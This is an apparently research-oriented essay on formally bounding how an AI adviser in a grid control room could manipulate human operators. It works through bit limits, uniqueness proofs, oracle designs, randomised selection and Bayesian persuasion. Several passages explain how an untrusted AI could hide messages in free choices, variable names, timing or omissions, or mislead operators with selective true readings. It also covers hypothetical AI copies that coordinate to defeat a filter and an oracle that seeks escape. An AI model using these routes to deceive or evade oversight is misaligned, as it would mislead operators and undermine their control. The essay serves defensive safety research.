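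The robots combine a restricted vocabulary with physical work that engineers can model. By the count above, the script alone does not make them safe, since someone who hears "please step back" on a flat roof may step over the edge. But a developer can test how volunteers on the ground respond to each line of a twenty-line script. The example therefore answers the prediction of paralysis, though only for machines limited to a few phrases. It does not address the question about radical changes of mind, because twenty lines about roof work will not change anyone's ideas.

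To address the second form of paralysis, Dalrymple suggested an objective that penalises a system for fixing more facts about the world than its task requires. The system would aim for the outcomes expected if the goal had happened to come true by itself, and would lose points for any further change. As a fail-safe, he also proposed limiting the system's objectives to a limited period. The commenter doubted both ideas. People want some facts fixed that no specification mentions, and the penalty can discourage the system from fixing those too. An objective that ends after a set period seems to guarantee nothing about what happens later. A limit such as one catastrophe per thousand years, Dalrymple's example of a reasonable threshold, would also allow many highly undesirable futures that contain no catastrophe as the specification defines it.

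Dalrymple proposed a stricter rule for very capable systems. Until researchers have solved alignment in the ambitious sense, where a system reliably shares human values, he thought very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving the systems' agreed goals in the world. For example, a system's work on solar panels may lower someone's electricity bill and change their mind about solar power, but the system should not argue with them about it. This rule would delay general-purpose chatbots at that level of capability until alignment is solved. He did not think large economic growth depended on them, because society could agree on specifications and safeguards for many narrow uses instead.

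The commenter replied that this only makes the malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly, which is not what people expect from something called "guaranteed safe". Dalrymple had already raised the possibility that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in its engineering designs. He expected penalties on complexity and on biased choices between equally complex designs to make this risk acceptably small, but the commenter doubted that they would be enough. Indirect influence also doesn't require a hidden message. Suppose the adviser sends the operator nothing and switches lines itself, as agreed. The operator sees the load on a line jump for no visible reason, takes it for a fault and reaches for the override. In the derivation, a "message" is therefore any output, including switching, that a person can perceive and respond to differently than to silence.

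The commenter was right about guarantees, because a proof that allows for any response to what people see rules out visible results as well as speech. Dalrymple's line still has practical value, since a system's actions on power lines are far less likely to mislead an operator than the paragraphs it could write, and a designer can display the reason for each switch. But the proof still needs an assumption about how people respond.

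The commenter concluded more generally that a developer cannot have a system that both helps in ways nobody had considered and is unable to produce harmful output. This is plainly true for a list of individually checked messages. The list contains only what someone thought of beforehand, so an operator who faces an unanticipated fault will get no useful message about it. An interlock is less restrictive because it allows the adviser to send something entirely new, though it forbids the operator to act on some of it.

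### Can a model of people be both true and tight?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious AI threats all involve complex real environments that include human beings. He did not see how anyone could obtain strong guarantees without precise models of human bodies and minds, and he expected neither the models nor the data for them soon. Researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of one human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

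His example of a chatbot and misinformation is closer to the control room. The builder of the world model cannot know what a reader will do with an answer. The reader might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind the model should represent. The harm is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

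Dickson contrasts this with a case where verification worked. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The result covered errors in the program's design, but not the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. The safety of an AI adviser similarly depends on both its code, which engineers know how to verify, and the conduct of the people who read its output.

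Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers Dickson and several others. On modelling, she mainly argues for sound over-approximation, in which a model has to be accurate but not exact, like a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She adds that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that this approach at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them.

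Ammann applies the same idea to one of Dickson's examples. He had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating the whole human body. She replies that we can guarantee a virus will not infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If none of the viral proteins can help the virus enter a cell, it cannot infect. She notes that this cautious test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

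This shows that a guarantee does not require precision. Neither the bound of 1 in 100,000 overrides nor an interlock relies on neuroscience. But the virus example works because every virus must pass through a particular step to infect someone, and biochemists can study that step separately from the rest of the body. It is hard to name such a step for harmful advice. A harmful message must be read and understood before it can hurt anyone, but so must a useful one before it can help, so a test at that step would reject both. The difficulty is finding a true bound on human behaviour that is tight enough to let a useful system pass.

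In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and non-vacuous, or that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. He had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, was offered co-authorship, and later gave a critical talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". He also complained that advocates defend feasibility by discussing closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue for importance by citing the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI. He allowed that these are often different advocates.

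His first claim goes too far for domains without people in the loop, since chip designers have used sound abstractions for decades. For people, the 81 operators illustrate his point. An envelope that includes all of them is sound but lets nothing useful pass. An envelope that includes only the 16 who never override lets everything pass, but it is false. A useful envelope has to lie somewhere between these two, and one is logically possible. An envelope for the interlocked control room is easy to write because it can include all 81 operators. Nobody in the exchange offered one for an adviser that writes free text to an operator with a working override.

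Another commenter, a self-described fan of formal verification who had done part of a PhD on automatic programming, asked how to produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI system will not exploit it. Ammann had written that the approach is meant for AI systems that may no longer be safe to interact with directly, partly because they could model and exploit human psychology. The commenter suspected that the proposal amounted to not building such systems, or to using them only for tasks where a verifier can check that an answer is both correct and the only correct one. In the second case, they asked what fraction of economically valuable work remained.

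Another commenter gave the most concrete answer in the discussion, which was to assume that people are safe from any attack that uses fewer than N bits of information. The commenter admitted that nobody knows good values for N, and that a thousand hostile bits in one minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand spread over a year. This is at least the right kind of assumption, because it is about how people respond and someone could test it. But it doesn't follow from the messages being short. A choice between silence and one fixed message carries a single bit, and with two messages the collapse still occurs for 2 of the 9 response functions. Whether people can withstand even one bit depends on the people and on what they take the bit to mean.

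Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. Someone else thought this unfair, as the paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. The driving study by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle now provides a modest example on the narrower matter of human behaviour. Its models of drivers are restrictive enough that an automatic controller has a chance of winning against them, so they are not vacuous in Hatfield-Dodds's sense. But the models came from simulations, and he would dispute that they include everything real drivers do.

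### Where Ammann draws the line

Ammann concedes much of what the critics say about people. She thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as managing electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She does not consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety in it formally. She also considers it less suitable for problems that depend on individuals' actions in ways that do not average out through something like the law of large numbers.

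She gives no figure for the fraction of valuable work this covers. She argues that although each application may be narrow, the method for producing them is general, so many narrow systems could together do a wide range of work. She also argues that securing software and critical infrastructure would make it harder for hostile people or AI systems to cause havoc, even if the approach never extends to conversation. A commenter on her reply thought better software security would be welcome but hardly an AI safety agenda. ARIA's shift towards cybersecurity still makes sense for this problem, because a proof that a program has no exploitable memory error needs no envelope for its users.

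Her list of good applications includes electrical grids, and engineers do understand voltages and loads well. But the harm in the control-room example depends on whether a single operator overrides a relay during a shift. A developer might conclude from "electrical grids" that the adviser is in scope, or from "individual humans' actions" that it isn't. The better reading of her criteria is that a system that plans power flows is in scope, but the messages it sends to the operator are not, unless something like an interlock makes the operator's choice harmless.

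The same division applies to other items on the list. A supply chain planner is in scope as long as its guarantee concerns stock and lorries. If it guarantees that no warehouse runs empty, and this depends on a purchasing manager accepting the planner's advice, the manager's response belongs in the world model too.

### When errors average out

Ammann's mention of the law of large numbers suggests that crowds are easier to bound than individuals. The law states that the average of many independent trials settles close to its expected value. Suppose an adviser serves 1,000 people, and each makes a harmful error with probability 1%. If they err independently, the expected number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation of

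√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

More than 20 errors would occur only about 0.15% of the time. No one can predict who will err, but an envelope for the total number of errors could be both narrow and nearly certain to hold, which seemed unachievable for a single operator.

Now suppose the adviser sends all 1,000 people the same message, and with probability 1% it misleads everybody. Each person still errs with probability 1%, and the expected number of errors is still 10, but the actual number is always either 0 or 1,000. Someone who studied only one of these people, even for years, could not tell this case from the one in which people err independently.

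Most real cases lie in between. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two people, the variance of the total is

n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ),

where n is the number of people and p the probability of an error. For 1,000 people and 1% this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

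A correlation of 0.01 is far too small to notice between two colleagues, but it more than triples the spread. At that correlation, the standard deviation of the share of people who err stays near one percentage point even in a population of millions, which is about as large as the expected share of one per cent.

The law of large numbers still holds here, but separately for each message, because a crowd averages out differences between people and everyone in it receives the same message. Suppose that 0.5% of people err after an ordinary message and 50.5% err after a misleading one. If 1 message in 100 is misleading, the overall error rate is again 1%. But after a misleading message, the 1,000 people will make about 505 errors, give or take 16, so a disaster is almost certain. A developer can therefore use the law for crowds after bounding the error rate for every message the system may send.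 This bound is again an output-dependent envelope.

The calculation also assumes that the misleading message occurs by chance, 1 time in 100, a rate taken from an earlier system. But a system selects its messages, and one whose training rewarded quick compliance may send the misleading message every time. Without a limit on the policy, the worst case is 50.5%, however large the crowd.

A designer can restore some independence by splitting the audience. If 100 groups of ten people each get a separately composed message, and a misleading message fools everyone in its group and nobody else, the standard deviation falls from 99.5 to about 10. This only works if the messages go wrong independently. A hundred copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make similar mistakes when given similar readings, and people in different groups may also talk to each other. If the task allows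 the delay, sending messages to a few groups first and waiting for the results is probably more dependable.

Correlated errors affect the safety specification as well as the envelope. The claim in the control-room example is that there is at most 1 override per 10,000 shifts. With 100 control rooms and three shifts a day, that rate allows about 11 overrides a year, scattered over different sites and nights. It also allows none for about nine years, followed by an override in all 100 rooms during the same shift, after one shared message. The grid might absorb the scattered overrides but black out if all 100 happened together. The specification for an adviser that serves more than one room should therefore also limit how many overrides can happen at once.

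## Limiting what the system can say

An adviser that can write anything can tailor each message to its reader. If it has data on which operators are tired or distrust the relay, it can send each of them the message most likely to lead to an override. A developer can reduce this danger by limiting the system to a short list of messages. The proof still needs an assumption about people, but a short list makes the assumption easier to state and test.

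### What each extra bit costs

A choice between two messages carries one bit of information, and a choice among 2ᵏ messages carries k bits. Suppose experiments have shown that each message on a list, when every operator gets it regardless of who they are, leads to an override in at most 1 in 100,000 shifts. Now let the adviser choose, and assume the worst, that it knows exactly how the operator on duty would respond to each message. It can then cause an override whenever at least one message on the list would set this operator off. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

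P(some message sets the operator off) ≤ 2ᵏ × 1/100,000.

| Bits | Messages | Overrides per 100,000 shifts, at most | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | no |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | no |

Statisticians use the same argument, with data in place of the control-room operator. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who choose their next test after seeing results from the same data. If the earlier results fit into k bits, they can lead to at most 2ᵏ different next steps. If each of those steps would mislead with probability β when fixed in advance, the step the analyst actually takes misleads with probability at most 2ᵏβ.

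The true rate may be far below this ceiling of 8 in 100,000. If the same few operators override whatever they read, choosing among messages doesn't help the adviser, and the rate stays at 1 in 100,000. It reaches the ceiling only if each of the eight messages leads a different group of operators to override. A proof has to use the ceiling unless there is evidence that the groups overlap.

When the messages differ in risk, the ceiling is the sum of their individual rates. If a report of a faulty relay leads to an override in 1 of 100 shifts, that rate alone is a hundred times the limit. The list can't include the report unless something other than the adviser, such as the relay's self-test, controls when it is sent.

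Even mild messages take a long time to test. If no override occurs, it takes about 300,000 shifts to conclude with 95% confidence that one message leads to an override in fewer than 1 in 100,000 shifts. Testing eight messages would take 2.4 million shifts, or about 22 years across 100 desks.

Repetition then uses up the allowance quickly. Twenty one-bit answers, one per shift, take less than a week at a single desk and allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different transcripts. If the probability of an override is 1 in 100,000 for each fixed transcript, the sum over all transcripts is above 10, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To stay within the limit, each transcript would have to lead to an override less than once in 10 billion cases, which can't be tested because fewer than 10 billion people are alive.

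### One answer or none

The strictest arrangement gives the system no choice among correct answers. In her reply to critics, Ammann proposed that a verifier should demand proof that an answer is correct and that no other answer is. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. She offered this as a defence against steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.

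Suppose the adviser has to say which of 12 lines to switch off for maintenance, and 40 of the 2¹² = 4,096 combinations keep every load within its limit. An adviser free to name any of the 40 can convey about 5.3 bits through its choice. If the developer, without input from the adviser, asks instead for the cheapest safe combination and breaks ties by line number, only one combination qualifies. Software can confirm this by checking all 4,096.

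With 100 lines there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check, so the verifier needs a proof of uniqueness. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) works out when such proofs exist. In its setting, a verifier with limited computing time questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Each problem has one "canonical" solution, and whatever the prover does, the verifier must with high probability either output that solution or reject.

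They found a protocol for graph isomorphism, the problem of matching up the points of two networks so that their connections coincide. The prover shows that its matching comes first in alphabetical order, using only a constant number of exchanges with the verifier. They also showed that a constant number is very unlikely to be enough for NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. If it were enough, the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be distinct, would collapse. A longer exchange can prove uniqueness even for these problems, but in the known method the prover uses much more computing power than finding a solution is thought to take.

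Many planning and scheduling problems are at least that hard. But for problems that computers can already solve in reasonable time, *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which checking that a solution is canonical takes much less time than finding it. Uniqueness proofs are therefore most practical for routine calculations, where there is the least reason to consult a powerful, untrusted AI system.

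In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to do without a uniqueness proof. He imagined a hostile system behind a filter that checks mathematical proofs and tells people only whether it received a valid one. People ask a fresh copy of the system for a proof of length 1, another for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. They then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and determine each remaining digit the same way until they have the whole proof. It is the shortest and alphabetically earliest proof the copies could find, so no copy chose it for its side effects.

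The scheme needs every copy to produce a proof whenever it can. Christiano proposed to reward copies that did and destroy those that didn't. Commenters objected that the copies might coordinate without communicating, with some withholding short, harmless proofs so that the search ends at a longer one containing a message. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

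One commenter suggested that the filter should also demand a proof that the answer is the shortest. Christiano thought that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in a hundred years, but he very much doubted that they could prove they had found its shortest proof.

Even with a perfect uniqueness proof, the system still conveys one bit by either giving a plan or giving none. An operator who gets no plan on the coldest night of the year may conclude that no safe plan exists and use the override. An officer might ask a trusted system whether the missiles on a radar screen are real, and a one-bit reply could start a war. The number of bits measures how many replies the system could have given, but the stakes depend on the question. In the bound, a "yes" to the officer has a high rate of disaster even if nobody selected it, so the calculation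 can't start from 1 in 100,000.

### Capping the entropy of the choice

When uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper bound on the entropy of the system's choice among valid answers. Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is. If the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of pᵢ × log₂(1/pᵢ), which equals log₂ n for n equally likely answers.

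Because entropy is an average, it can hide rare occasions when the system has many messages to choose from. Suppose an adviser sends the same routine message on 99% of shifts. On the rest, it picks the worst of 1,024 other messages for the operator on duty, and these picks are spread evenly over many operators. The entropy is only 0.18 bits, but the rate of overrides may reach 1,024 in 100,000 on those shifts and about 11 in 100,000 overall, which is above the limit. Using 0.18 in place of k in the formula would give 1.1 in 100,000. The cap should therefore apply to the number of valid answers on each occasion.

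A harmful adviser can also have low entropy. If it always sends each operator the worst possible message, anyone who knows the operator can predict the message, so the adviser's choice has no entropy given the operator. The limit should therefore be on how much the choice depends on the operator's weaknesses. Dwork and colleagues define a suitable measure, called max-information. In this setting, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the message could raise the probability that a particular operator is on duty. If max-information is at most k bits, choosing among messages multiplies the rate of overrides by at most 2ᵏ, however many messages are on the list.

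A developer can therefore limit what the system knows as well as what it can say. An adviser with 1,024 messages stays within 8 in 100,000 if its choice can depend on only three bits of data about the operator. Withholding the rest of that data is hard. The adviser needs readings from the grid, which may show who is on duty because some operators work mostly at night, and the operators' past replies show even more about them.

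### Lists and scripts

A fixed list of allowed answers removes the need for a single correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose such a list for an oracle that can act only by answering questions. In their worst case, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest reward by escaping, and at least one possible output would bring about its release. Such an oracle will find and use that output unless the list excludes it. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, they suggest estimating the length K of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

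Their design also requires the oracle's reward to depend on its next answer alone. Otherwise it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message. If someone can check it by then, the developers reward and shut down the first oracle before they start the next.

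This removes the motive to plan a series of answers, but the person reading them still remembers them all. Two oracles that each care only about the next reply can together wear down an operator without planning to. The 2ᵏ bound applies to the whole transcript, and even a single five-bit answer fails in the control room, where the bound is 32 in 100,000.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also restrict the questions the oracle is asked. In one of their examples, the oracle picks the stock from a list of companies that will do best next week, and its reward is higher the better that stock ranks. Investors who hear the answer may bid up the price and make it true. A good question has the same best answer whether or not the oracle replies. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. "Will tonight's operator override the relay?" is a bad question for the control room,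 even though the answer is only one bit.

One entry in Armstrong's 2019 *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions, proposed that people write several screenplays to raise support for life extension research and that the oracle rank them by expected impact. This is attractive because people write every word, so the oracle can't insert a message of its own. Five screenplays can still be ranked in 120 orders, so the ranking can convey almost seven bits. The entry also proposed basing the oracle's reward on box office receipts or the change in opinion polls, which would reward it for picking the most persuasive text.

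A script is looser than a list because its sentences have gaps to fill in. With 40 lines and 100 percentages, the sentence "Line 17 is at 84% of its limit" has 4,000 versions, or about 12 bits. A developer can remove nearly all of them by having ordinary software copy the numbers from the instruments, so that the adviser decides only which sentence to use. Even then, a script of 20 fixed sentences has a ceiling of 20 in 100,000, twice what the claim allows. Fixed rules, such as one that triggers a certain sentence whenever a load passes 90%, can lower the ceiling further, but each rule moves part of the adviser's job to conventional software.

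A system that can word its answers freely has a choice of messages even when its opinion is fixed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answer may well choose the phrasing that makes its prediction self-fulfilling. A 40-character message of letters and spaces carries about 190 bits. For the bound to hold, each such message on its own must lead to an override in at most about 1 in 10⁶¹ cases.

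### A safe number of bits

A developer could assume, as a forum commenter proposed, that people are safe from fewer than N hostile bits, instead of testing messages one by one. The commenter combined this assumption with Ammann's one-bit answers, so that each person may use the system no more than N times. The proposal relies on the psychological premise that a clever speaker may manipulate someone over a long conversation, but no short phrase can.

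The assumption is plausible for persuasion by argument or by slowly winning trust. It fails for the officer at the radar screen, who doesn't need persuading because he already plans to act on the answer. The assumption would have to exclude such questions or set a separate N for each kind. It is also stronger than it sounds, since "safe below 21 bits" requires all of the roughly one million possible transcripts of twenty one-bit answers to be safe.

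N also has to depend on the period, as the commenter recognised. At three bits per shift, one desk receives 3,285 bits in a year, so a limit per shift needs a yearly limit as well. If the operators share information, the yearly limit has to apply to the group.

A filter that counts only words will miss other channels. If an answer may arrive at any second within ten minutes, its timing can carry another 9.2 bits. Christiano's filter prevents this by accepting a proof only in the first ten minutes and always reporting when they end. The forum commenter also mentioned that a system could send messages through its energy use, or through its internal workings if staff inspect them. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* makes a similar point about the heat and electromagnetic radiation that any computation gives off. N also doesn't cover physical influence. A system that controls a building's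 ventilation could affect people's judgement without sending them any bits, and the commenter wanted separate proofs for the physical environment.

Since nobody knows a safe value of N, the commenter suggested using the first few bits to find a higher one, or testing the system on volunteers who would then be killed or frozen to keep them out of society. The first idea is circular if the system under suspicion supplies the research, because it would benefit from an estimate that is too high. The second is monstrous, and it would show only how those volunteers responded to the particular messages that system sent.

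### Messages hidden in the free choices

Many useful outputs are long. If a program has 1,000 places where either of two variable names would do, the system that writes it can encode 1,000 bits in its choice of names, even if a verifier has proved that the program works. The system could use them to leave a message for an engineer or for a later copy of itself.

Dalrymple proposed discouraging such messages by penalising complexity and biased choices between equally complex designs. Both penalties would come from training with a GFlowNet objective, under which a system learns to sample solutions in proportion to their reward. The commenter who doubted these penalties pointed out that a system can also manipulate people by leaving things out. Suppose an adviser may include or omit each of ten true readings, one of which is a failed self-test, giving it 1,024 possible reports. Omitting the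 failed self-test makes a report shorter, so a penalty on complexity favours the omission. The penalty on biased choices doesn't apply, because the reports with and without the self-test differ in length.

A fixed form that always shows all ten readings is a better remedy. It works because the developer knows beforehand what the report should contain, which is rarely true of research advice. Dalrymple wanted to fund a test of his penalties on deliberately deceptive models by the end of 2025. The commenter approved but thought a good result would mean only that nobody had yet found a way the method was unsafe.

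In *Unexploitable search* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute formalised this problem. A system earns close to the best achievable reward on a task with many good solutions, and uses its choice among them either to pursue a secret second goal or to encode hidden bits. They argue that if no one can send many hidden bits through the choice of solution, pursuing a secret goal will also be difficult. One of their examples is an AI that gives researchers sound advice on which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention what they have overlooked.

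Ammann's cap shrinks the set of possible answers, whereas *Unexploitable search* leaves it large and tries to make the choice among them random, so that it can't depend on anything secret. In theory, sampling answers in proportion to their reward would achieve this. But the researchers expect the exact optimum to be unreachable in most cases, and a system that hasn't reached it can raise the entropy of its answers by shuffling variable names while its important choices stay as biased as before.

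They also considered accepting only solutions that a random hash function, a kind of scrambling rule, maps to a string of zeros. Each extra zero excludes about half of the remaining solutions, until the system has hardly any choice. Christiano had suggested random constraints of this kind as a faster version of his scheme. But a long program might require thousands of zeros, and there is no efficient way to find a solution that meets so many arbitrary conditions.

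Their own proposal is a game between two models, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice, who can't see the test, produces a solution.
3. If the test doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good solution that passes the test.

If Alice always favoured one kind of solution, Bob could choose a test that it fails. Her best strategy, if she has unlimited computing power, is to choose evenly among all high-reward solutions. If, in addition, every bad solution has a good one near it with a similar reward, at least half of her outputs are good. Limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can express could keep trivial details such as variable names out of the game.

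One half is much higher than 1 in 10,000. The researchers had in mind tasks where no single failure is catastrophic and the danger comes from many small choices that all serve the same hidden goal. A critic objected that even a well-behaved Alice might have to produce bad outputs half the time, because Bob could reverse his tests so that they reject the good ones. A defender of the game replied that harmless solutions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so an Alice who gives only harmless solutions is already close to choosing evenly among all of them. But the defender doubted that the game could keep the total probability of, say, backdoors in code as low as high-stakes use would require. The critic preferred to train the model to stay close to how a careful human would continue the same work. The defender pointed out that this ties the system to human ability and needs a steady supply of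 human work.

A commenter asked how close the method was to containing a mildly superhuman system. The reply said it would give confidence in the method to train a model to write code with security holes, put it through the game, and see whether the rate of holes returns to normal. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but two studies suggest that language models are poor at choosing randomly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models on games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. It found that training models to be helpful and harmless also seemed to make them easier for a fixed opponent to beat.

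*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports how much an opponent could gain by studying six models in matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The opponent learned from half of each model's replies and played against the rest. It gained between 16% and 56% over its equilibrium payoff when the models chose unaided. When they could use an external randomiser, the gain was at most 14%, and for one model it was slightly negative. These models had an incentive to be unpredictable, but a system with something to hide would have a reason not to be, so the randomiser should make the choice itself instead of being a tool the system may use.

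This would help in the control room. If software lists all 40 safe switching plans and a fair draw picks one, the operator's weaknesses can't affect the choice. The factor of 2ᵏ disappears, and the rate stays at 1 in 100,000 if that is the rate for each plan. But the software must compile the full list, because an adviser that selects 10 plans for the draw can still influence the result through its selection.

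### What the limits cost

These arrangements suit different tasks:

| Task | What could work |
|---|---|
| Find the cheapest safe switching plan | One verified answer, with a rule for ties |
| Pick any of 40 equally good plans | A random draw from the full list |
| Say which of eight upgrades to fund | A fixed list, three bits |
| Report the load on each line | A script that instruments fill in |
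| Explain a fault nobody has seen before | None of them |

A question with a short list of possible answers may still be hard to use, because the developer has to know which answer to reward. If a funder follows an oracle's advice on which research project to support, nobody learns how the other projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does, which doubles the cost of each question.

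A system can sometimes give a long answer in small pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke think their design best suits questions that divide into parts someone can check one at a time. Conversations, research advice and designs for new programs seldom divide this way, because whether the first part is any good depends on the rest.

In the control room, the most serious loss is the adviser's ability to explain its plan. Under the strictest arrangement, it can tell the operator which lines to switch off but not why, because explaining would again let it choose what to mention. The operator can check the plan only as far as their own knowledge allows, and must otherwise follow it on trust or refuse it.

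## Assuming limits on how people respond to messages

An adviser that explains its plans has to write free text, and nobody can test every possible message. The proof therefore needs a general assumption about how people respond to what they read. Two assumptions from the research literature give numerical results. One is that operators weigh evidence rationally. The other is that operators respond to the adviser's messages as they would to a colleague's. This second assumption also requires the adviser to write much as a colleague would.

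### How far a rational reader can be moved

Economists usually model a rational reader as a Bayesian. Such a reader starts with a probability that a claim is true, called the prior, and revises it by comparing how likely the message would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The revised probability is called the posterior.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a biased speaker can gain from such a reader. In their example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses which investigation to run but must report its result honestly.

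The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are then correctly found "guilty" and 30 wrongly. A defendant with this result is guilty with probability one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

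The prosecutor cannot get a 61st. Let p be the prior, τ(m) the probability that message m occurs, and μ(m) the reader's belief after it. By Bayes' rule,

τ(m) · μ(m) = p · P(m | the claim is true).

The probabilities on the right add up to 1 over all messages, so

Σ τ(m) · μ(m) = p.

Beliefs therefore average back to the prior, and a message can raise the reader's belief only if other messages would have lowered it. Now keep only the messages that take the belief to a threshold t or above. Dropping the others cannot increase the sum, and each remaining term is at least τ(m) · t. Therefore

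P(belief reaches t) ≤ p/t.

For the judge, the bound is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the distribution of beliefs, so a tighter bound requires a further assumption.

In the control room example, suppose the relay is faulty in 1 of 20,000 shifts and operators override it only when they think the chance of a fault is at least 50%. Then p/t is 1 in 10,000, so the claim just holds, whatever the adviser writes. The worst adviser under this assumption reports every real fault and an equal number of invented ones, so a reviewer who checked only for missed faults would find no errors.

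The threshold depends on how bad the operator thinks each error would be. An operator who considers a missed fault nine times as bad as a needless override should act once the probability of a fault reaches one tenth. The adviser can then add nine false alarms for each real fault, so the bound is 1 in 2,000, five times what the claim allows.

The bound also covers a whole conversation. If we treat the conversation as ending as soon as the operator's belief reaches t, the final belief still averages p, so the probability of ever reaching t is again at most p/t. This bound is the same for twenty messages about tonight's relay as for one, whereas the 2ᵏ bound on selection grows with each reply. It also covers what the operator learns from their own instruments, because the averaging applies to everything the operator learns.

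### What the operator has to know

So far p has stood for both the real rate of faults and the rate that operators believe in. Suppose these differ, and call the believed rate p′. A message can take the operator to t only if a healthy relay produces it at most p′/(1 − p′) × (1 − t)/t times as often as a faulty one does. The bound becomes

p + (1 − p) × p′/(1 − p′) × (1 − t)/t.

If faults occur in 1 of 20,000 shifts but operators believe the rate is 1 in 2,000, perhaps after a bad month, the bound at a threshold of one half rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 5.5 in 10,000. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* analyses persuasion between people with different priors. A wrong prior is the more manageable kind of error, because the formula still gives a limit and a developer can ask operators how often they think relays fail.

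An operator may also override the relay for other reasons, such as an order from a supervisor or news of a fire. If believing any one of ten such claims is enough, and each has a prior of 1 in 20,000, the adviser can choose which to promote, and the bound is ten times as high.

The threshold must also stay fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow prohibit the sender from making payments or changing what is at stake for the receiver, and Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion from incentives such as payments and threats. A real adviser can write that a backup relay would catch any mistake. That makes a needless override seem less harmful, which could lower the threshold from one half to one tenth. An author could treat the backup relay as another uncertain fact with its own prior, but every such fact enlarges the model. A participant in *bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion about applying this theory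 to persuasive AI, expected that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

The hardest condition to meet is that the reader understands how the sender chooses its messages. The judge sees which investigation the prosecutor picked, but an operator usually can't see which readings the adviser left out.

Suppose the relay has 20 sensors. A faulty relay makes all of them look suspicious, and a healthy one makes each look suspicious independently with probability 1%. The adviser shows the operator two readings, and the operator assumes they were picked at random. Two randomly picked readings from a healthy relay would both look suspicious with probability 1 in 10,000, so seeing two suspicious readings raises the operator's belief in a fault from 1 in 20,000 to one third. But the adviser shows two suspicious readings whenever two exist, which happens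 in 1.7% of shifts with a healthy relay. An operator who overrides when their belief reaches one tenth would do so in all of those shifts, about 34 times as often as p/t allows, although every statement they read was true. An operator who knew how the adviser selects readings would raise their belief only to about 0.3%.

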